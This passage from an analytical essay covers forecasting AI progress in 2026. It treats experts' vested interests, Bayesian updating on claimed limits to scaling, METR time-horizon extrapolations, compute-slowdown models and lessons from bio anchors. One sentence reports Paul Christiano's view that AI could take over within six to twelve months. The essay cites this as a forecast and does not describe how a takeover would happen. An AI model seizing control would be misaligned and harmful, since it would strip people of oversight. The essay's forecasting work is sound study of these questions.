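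The ranking of the groups may already have changed. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, and AGI three years earlier. They seem to have learned from their mistakes faster, so a rule like "trust AI experts over superforecasters" could soon be out of date.

### Interests on both sides

Companies that sell computation benefit when people believe more of it will keep helping. Nvidia, which advertises a 25-fold efficiency gain, is an obvious example. Fu's employer and Anthropic have the same interest. AAAI's chapter on hardware had contributors from Nvidia and Google, who know the subject better than almost anyone but work for companies that sell computation.

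Most academics have the opposite interest, which gets less attention. They can't afford to train a leading model, so their work becomes more important if scale stops mattering. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety asks whether academics need much larger computing budgets or whether scale will soon "start to matter less". It also says that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after the field promised too much and went through several slumps. That habit protects a researcher's reputation, but it can make forecasts too cautious.

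Some critics have businesses based on a different approach. Sutskever co-founded a company to pursue superintelligence through research, and LeCun left Meta to start one that works on world models. Dettmers has built his career on making models run on modest hardware. Forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected when the Forecasting Research Institute described superforecasters as "bullish" about how soon AI would match them. The company maintains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the best results will come from superforecasters working with AI.

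A claim that serves the speaker's interest may still be true, but if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true, we learn little from it and have to look at the data behind it. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. For example, the OpenAI employees who admitted in late 2024 that Orion was a disappointment had little to gain by it. Dettmers's report of a useful model at 1.5 bits per parameter is credible partly because it undermines his own claim that shorter number formats could bring no further gains.

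*Pacing the Frontier* is harder to judge. Its signatories ask the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI development, which could cost their employers money. But the statement also implies that those employers have built something extraordinarily powerful, and AAAI notes that some critics suspect companies of stressing extreme outcomes for their own benefit. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who would at least know if progress inside the labs had stalled.

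### Who changed their minds in 2026

The clearest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their forecasts had hardly moved (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At the time, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 AI would become so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. By 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

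Others moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but complains that people should have made them months ago, since METR mostly confirmed what the labs had been saying.

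Changing one's mind because of evidence is a good sign, and the AI Futures Project published its reasoning and asked for corrections. Still, these forecasters were all responding to one heavily redacted assessment of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project also became known for a scenario set in 2027, and returning to that year makes its earlier work look better.

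Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, changed his mind on a narrower and better-tested question, whether language models can compete with the best human forecasters. He had written that they couldn't. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he conceded that they were close, after AI agents took five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest. He discloses that he works with a company that makes such agents, but anyone can check the contest results.

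Most people's views changed much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The AI100 panel was still sceptical about scaling in November. Its chairman, Wooldridge, had also served on AAAI's panel, and Norvig, another AI100 panellist, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI, so the two reports are not fully independent.

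Experts can reasonably keep their view when new evidence doesn't bear on it. A language model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence about the supply of electricity, but it should matter a great deal to someone who had argued that such models can't produce new ideas. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". A sceptic who was that confident and wrong should explain which part of the argument failed.

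Williams, a philosopher, describes a more careful position, responsible scepticism, and counts Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and Arvind Narayanan among those who hold it. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly. They don't deny models' real abilities or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stop improving. Their doubts are about speed and scale. They think AI may improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, become strong in some areas and weak in others, and take longer to change the economy.

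Williams concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the enthusiasts might be right. His position fits the record better than either extreme, since forecasters have recently underestimated AI abilities but been about right on the economy. Most of the evidence for limits on chips, power and money supports this kind of scepticism, because it gives reasons to expect slower growth but doesn't show that growth will stop.

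### Matching the expert to the limit

The last row of this table has no obvious expert, because nobody has had enough practice predicting when AI as a whole will slow down.

| Kind of limit | Whose word counts for most | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Law of physics | Physicists | The least energy or time that a specified kind of machine needs |
| End of a chip technology | Chip designers and manufacturing engineers, especially when rival companies agree | What the next generation or two will probably deliver |
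| Power and chip supply | Utilities, chip manufacturers and analysts who count orders and building sites | How much capacity companies can add in the next few years, and roughly at what price |
| Shortage of text | Researchers who measure data sets and train on repeated or synthetic text | When a given way of training will run out, and what a substitute costs |
| Money | Accountants and investors who have read the company's filings | How long the company can keep up its present spending |
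| Theorem | Complexity theorists, with a proof checker where possible | That the conclusion follows for the machine and assumptions described |
| Diminishing returns | Researchers who run the largest training runs and publish their measurements | The shape of the curve over the range they measured |
| Missing ability | People who test current models on the task itself | That present models fail, and whether recent ones fail less |
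| Slowdown of AI as a whole by a given date | Forecasters and specialists together, with their past errors in view | A rough probability |

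## How a claimed limit should change a forecast

In December 2025, Dettmers forecast that scaling had one year left, perhaps two. He knows chips well but has a poor record on dates, so his forecast deserves some weight. The five steps below turn that weight into numbers. The inputs are illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

### From a claim to a probability

The first step is to restate the claim as a measurable prediction with a date. "Scaling has a year left" is vague about what models will be able to do. A testable version is that by the end of 2027, METR's time horizon will be doubling every 12 months instead of every 3.6. Dettmers might prefer another measure, but anyone could check this one.

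Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did something similar for the opposite claim, that progress in 2025 would be very fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled finding some arguments for this claim reasonably compelling and wrote that such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. The horizon was much shorter, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

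The second step is to find which input the claimed limit applies to, such as chips, algorithms, data or money. Dettmers's argument about data movement applies only to what each chip can do. His forecast about scaling holds only if labs also can't or won't buy many more chips.

The effect of a limit also depends on what could replace the limited input, such as longer training runs or better algorithms. Some of these substitutes may themselves depend on that input. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from innovations that help more as training compute grows. Innovations that help equally at every scale accounted for less than a tenth of the total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that is equivalent to doubling compute at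 10¹⁵ FLOP and to increasing it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If most algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way, a limit on compute would slow that progress too.

The fourth step is to set a prior and update it. The base rate of a slowdown after a prominent claim is about 20%. The prior should be lower here because the slowdown has to be large and begin within about a year, but chip supplies and funding are already strained, which is a reason to raise it. A prior of 15% is a compromise.

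The likelihood ratio should measure what sets this claim apart from the others in the base rate, because the base rate already takes into account that somebody made a claim. Suppose that 60% of the claims that came true rested on evidence as specific as Dettmers's measurements of chips, and 30% of those that failed did. The ratio is then 2, and

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{0.15}{0.85} \times 2 \approx 0.35$$

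which gives a new probability of 26%. On the same assumptions, a prominent claim without such evidence would have a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and should lower the probability to 9%. If every claim of a limit raises a forecaster's estimate, including the badly argued ones, something is wrong with the method.

The last step is to run the forecast with the limit and without it, and weight the two results by their probabilities.

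### A working year of work

Take as the target a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. The best public models reach about 27 hours, as measured by Kinniment and colleagues. If the doubling time D stays constant,

$$\text{months to target} = D \times \log_2 \frac{2000}{27} \approx 6.2\,D$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon reaches the target in 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. In the slow case, it grows at the present rate for a year and doubles 3.3 times, then takes 12 months for each of the remaining 2.9 doublings. It reaches the target after about 46 months, in the autumn of 2030.

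| | Exact dates, before | Exact dates, after | Uncertain dates, before | Uncertain dates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the slow case | 15% | 26% | 15% | 26% |
| Median | 22 months | 22 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| Mean | 26 months | 29 months | 28 months | 31 months |
| 80th percentile | 22 months | 46 months | 35 months | 41 months |

"Before" uses only the prior, and "after" includes the evidence behind the claim. In the first pair of columns, 22 and 46 months are the only possible dates. The median stays at 22 months because the fast case still has more than half the probability. The 80th percentile rises from 22 to 46 months because the fast case's probability fell from 85% to 74%, which is below 80%.

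That jump is partly an artefact of having only two possible dates. The other columns assume that each date could be wrong, with about a two-thirds chance that the true date is within a factor of 1.4 of it. The 80th percentile then moves by six months and the median by about two months. The claim still affects the late dates most, but by much less.

For this reason, the same claim can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another. A government that wants safeguards in place before such a system could plausibly exist should keep almost the same deadline, but an investor who needs to be 80% sure that the system will exist by the time a loan is due should allow more time.

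### What would move the median

Stronger evidence for the claim could move the median. With a 15% prior, the slow case becomes more likely than not once the likelihood ratio passes 5.7. A higher prior would have the same effect. Claims about a well-established limit on a component had a base rate of about 33%, and with that prior a ratio of 2 brings the slow case to about 50%. The rule that a limit claim mostly changes the tail therefore holds only while the claim is fairly unlikely.

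The doubling time affects the forecast more. Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, the target would be 43, 38 and 28 months away. If the assumed pace were 25% too fast, so that the true doubling time was 4.5 months, the median would move almost six months later, about twice as far as the limit claim moved the mean.

Errors in the starting point matter less. If METR's horizons are too long by a factor of 2.3, which an analysis of the human task times suggested was possible, the target is 1.2 doublings further away, or about four months. METR's original paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also notes that these errors matter less in forecasts far into the future. In that paper, METR expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth somewhat and more investment in algorithms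 to offset part of the slowdown.

The choice of target also matters, because a target ten times longer adds a year to the forecast at the present rate. What a given horizon would mean for the world is also unclear. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues say that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They count this among the "huge weaknesses" of their earlier method.

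Faster growth would shift the mean arrival date less than slower growth would. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months after the first year, the target would be reached at month 17, only five months early, whereas in the slow case it is reached 24 months late. A forecaster who thinks growth is equally likely to speed up or slow down should therefore expect a mean arrival date later than 22 months.

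### How far technology trends stray

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how wrong a simple extrapolation tends to be. They collected the costs of 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They repeatedly extrapolated the trend from a few years of data, ignoring the later years, which gave more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

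They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year's surprise stays in the series, so surprises accumulate. In the simplest version, the typical error τ years ahead is roughly

$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where K is the size of a typical yearly surprise and m is the number of years used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from surprises still to come, and the second from having measured the trend imperfectly. Real errors were larger because a surprise in one year tends to continue into the next.

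Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger forecast errors, and few things have improved as fast as the time horizon. One of Farmer and Lafond's fits, applied with seven years of data, implies that a forecast two years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of about six in either direction, or about nine months of growth at the present rate. This estimate is rough because the time horizon is growing almost three times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the fastest technology in their sample (DNA sequencing), and another of their fits gives a larger error. Even so, the typical error is larger than the three-month change in the mean, so a single limit claim shouldn't dominate a forecast.

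Farmer and Lafond's sample favours trends that lasted, because they excluded thirteen technologies that hadn't improved reliably. These included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. For solar panels, which had improved by about 10% a year, they still gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

### Why 475 opinions are not 475 pieces of evidence

A survey of hundreds of experts seems to justify a very large likelihood ratio. But experts read the same papers and talk to one another, so many of them are wrong in the same direction. If n opinions have errors of equal size and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

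$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. The AAAI survey had 475 responses. With a correlation of 0.3, which is an assumption and not something anyone measured, they carry the information of about 3.3 independent opinions. Surveying a million people would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the 475 would be worth about 10.

Suppose an expert is 1.3 times as likely to express doubt if a slowdown is coming as if one isn't. Treating 475 such opinions as independent gives a combined likelihood ratio above 10⁵⁴, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. If they are worth only 3.3 independent opinions, the ratio is about 2.4. Even that would be too high for the AAAI survey, which didn't ask about a slowdown.

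Farmer and Lafond mention shared information, herding and vested interests as reasons to distrust expert forecasts. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three, and adding more forecasters of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

Statistical methods can share errors too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two ways of forecasting costs, one based on time and the other on how much the industry has produced. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. So when two such methods agree, the second adds little evidence that the forecast is right.

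### If compute grows more slowly

The worked example simply assumes that the doubling time rises to 12 months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to calculate it. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from running experiments, which also takes compute. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms settle into steady improvement at a proportional rate. Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that

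$$\text{growth rate of horizon} = c \times \text{growth rate of compute}$$

where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. If compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

As a partial test, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used much the same algorithms throughout. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long. The trend was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened slightly at the top. They inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, so the test is only weak support.

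The table applies their rule to the target of 2,000 hours. It assumes that the present fivefold yearly growth in training compute produces the present doubling time, and that the growth rate changes after one year.

| After one year | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5-fold | 3.6 months | 22 |
| Chips stop improving per dollar | 3.4-fold | 4.8 months | 26 |
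| Labs grow only as fast as chip production | 2.5-fold | 6.3 months | 30 |
| Chip sales level off | 1.6-fold, then less | 12 months, then longer | 72 |

If Dettmers is right about chips but labs keep increasing their spending as before, the delay is only about three months. A doubling time of 12 months requires compute growth to fall to about 1.6-fold a year, the rate in the first year after chip sales stop growing. Growth would keep slowing after that, so the target would be six years away. The slow case in the worked example therefore depends much more on spending and chip production than on the physics of moving data.

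Whitfill and colleagues ran the model on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The forecast date for a one-month horizon, about 167 hours of work, moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, as the flattening suggested, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

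The model's dates are already out of date. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach one month around September 2027, well before the 2029 date that the model gave without any slowdown. The rule also doesn't easily explain why the doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6. Under the rule, that should have required compute growth to rise from about fivefold a year to more than twentyfold. Training compute didn't grow that fast. Labs don't publish how much they spend on experiments, but a rise of that size is hard to reconcile with their budgets.

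One possible explanation is that AI now does some of the research. Whitfill and colleagues left this out of their model, and acknowledge that the model fails if AI labour can speed up progress without more compute. Adding human researchers to it changed little, since halving compute growth still reduced the horizon's growth by about 45%. AI labour could matter more because it can grow much faster than a human staff.

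Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence from Anthropic has ruled out the strongest version of the view that compute is a bottleneck. He thinks extra labour has already about doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute. He adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he considers the most plausible version of the view. He therefore moved strongly towards expecting automated AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting it to set off runaway progress.

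Tadepalli (2026) disputes the first part in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual amount of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

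The dispute affects how much any claim about supply should change a forecast. If Tadepalli is right, compute is still driving much of the progress, and the delays in the table are a reasonable guide. If Davidson is right, AI labour could make up for part of a shortage, and the delays would be shorter, at least until experiments became the bottleneck. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this yet, because the company doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

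### A model that evidence overtook

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how far a median can move when its inputs change. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 for several reasons, including a drop in the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

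In the November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In the median one, AI becomes good enough to replace a company's human researchers in February 2027. This is a correct way to update within a model, but it relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model, and they may be unusual in other ways too. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

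Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They used trends in how well AI chooses experiments, how much faster staff say they work, and what share of Anthropic's research tasks AI can do. Several of these inputs come from the same company in the same year, so the methods are far from independent.

Tadepalli objects persuasively to one of the inputs, informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of the staff or 30% of the team's compute. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for research labour and 1.10 to 1.12 times for progress overall. He thinks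 the true figure at Anthropic is higher, though not by a lot.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have a long right tail, for a reason that applies to limit claims generally. Someone at the project told a reader that compute and human labour will probably grow more slowly later on. If AI doesn't reach a milestone while those inputs are growing quickly, it may take many more years, so the probability is spread over later dates.

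Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Given this uncertainty, he says people should prepare for both cases, and he considers a plan bad if it would fail in either one.

### One wrong number in a good forecast

The best-known cautionary example for forecasters is bio anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AGI would arrive. She estimated how much computation AGI might take, partly from the computation in a human brain, and then how quickly effective compute would reach that amount. Her central date was in the 2050s.

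Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on how fast spending would rise and computation would get cheaper, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. This error and smaller ones in the same direction explain why effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year when she and Tom Davidson, who built a later version of the model, had expected 3.6-fold.

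Suppose that AGI requires 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that takes about 22 years. At the corrected rate of 10.7-fold, it takes about 12, and correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives about 13. Davidson's model gave a date of 2043, and rerunning it with the corrected inputs gave 2030.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, and she adjusted its result downwards. Later research found that the rate of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The model gave a less than 10%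 chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

A forecaster who includes a limit might study chip physics for months, then take the rate of algorithmic progress from a single paper and get the date wrong by a decade. The forecaster can reduce this risk by varying each input over its plausible range and spending the most time on the one that changes the date most. Cotra's view has changed a great deal since 2020. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

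### Objections to putting numbers on it

The base rate from chips and older neural networks is weak evidence about AI, so any prior from 5% to 45% is defensible. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a prior of 5% gives 10% for the slow case, and a prior of 45% gives 62%. The median is the same over most of that range but not at the top, and a forecaster should say so. People who reject the base rate on the grounds that AI has no precedent still rely on an unstated prior if they give a date for the end of progress or assume that it will continue.

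Some people suspect that forecasters choose their priors to get the answer they want. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined the conclusion of Cotra's bio anchors forecast, and that a different figure for algorithmic progress would have been offset by changes to other inputs. Scott Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom because she used the only study of its kind available. Nobody can prove either account. A forecaster can reduce this problem by writing down the prior before looking at the new evidence, and by publishing the likelihood ratio at which the conclusion would change. The same rules should apply to claims that progress is speeding up. Tadepalli complains that reactions to METR's report were suspiciously one-sided.

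The strongest objection is that every exponential trend ends, however often past claims of a limit have failed, so a forecast that never allows for an end will eventually be badly wrong. A forecaster can allow for this by giving the probability of a slowdown over a stated period. If a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening within ten years and the risk is the same each year, it has about a 2% chance in any one year, 36% in 20 years and 67% in 50. Knowing that a trend must end therefore matters much more for a forecast of 2076 than for one of 2028.

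The risk probably isn't the same each year, however, because the leading labs have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do for much longer. This is the main reason to put the chance of a slowdown starting so soon at 15%, when a constant risk would imply much less. The present trend could also end more mildly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, considers a return to seven-month doublings after two unusually fast years. Horizons would then stay about ten times longer than on the old trend. If the return came after one more year at the present pace, the 2,000-hour target would be about 32 months away.

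### Observations that should change the estimate

Anyone who takes a limit claim seriously should be able to say in advance what would make it more or less likely. The table starts from the 26% in the worked example and updates on one observation at a time. The percentages are rough judgements, and in the two middle columns only the ratio matters.

| Observation | Chance if progress is about to slow | Chance if it isn't | Probability of the slow case afterwards |
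|---|---|---|---|
| The time horizon takes more than six months to double in two METR updates in a row | 70% | 10% | 71% |
| The largest training runs grow 2.5-fold or less in a year | 80% | 30% | 48% |
| Computation per dollar in one fixed number format stays flat for two generations of GPUs | 50% | 20% | 47% |
| Another well-known expert makes the same argument without new data | 50% | 45% | 28% |
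| Researchers find large algorithmic gains that work equally well at small scale | 40% | 70% | 17% |
| Labs with far fewer chips close most of their gap with the leaders | 30% | 50% | 17% |
| The time horizon keeps doubling every four months or faster through 2027 | 10% | 70% | 5% |

Slower growth in training runs raises the estimate less than slower growth in the time horizon does, because labs could be using their chips for reinforcement learning or experiments instead. Several of these observations would tend to occur together, so multiplying all their likelihood ratios would count the same cause more than once. For example, if chip sales fell, training runs would grow more slowly, and the time horizon might too.

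Results can also plateau because a test has become too easy, as METR's earlier tasks did. Before treating a plateau as evidence of a limit, a forecaster should check that the test still contains tasks the best models usually fail.
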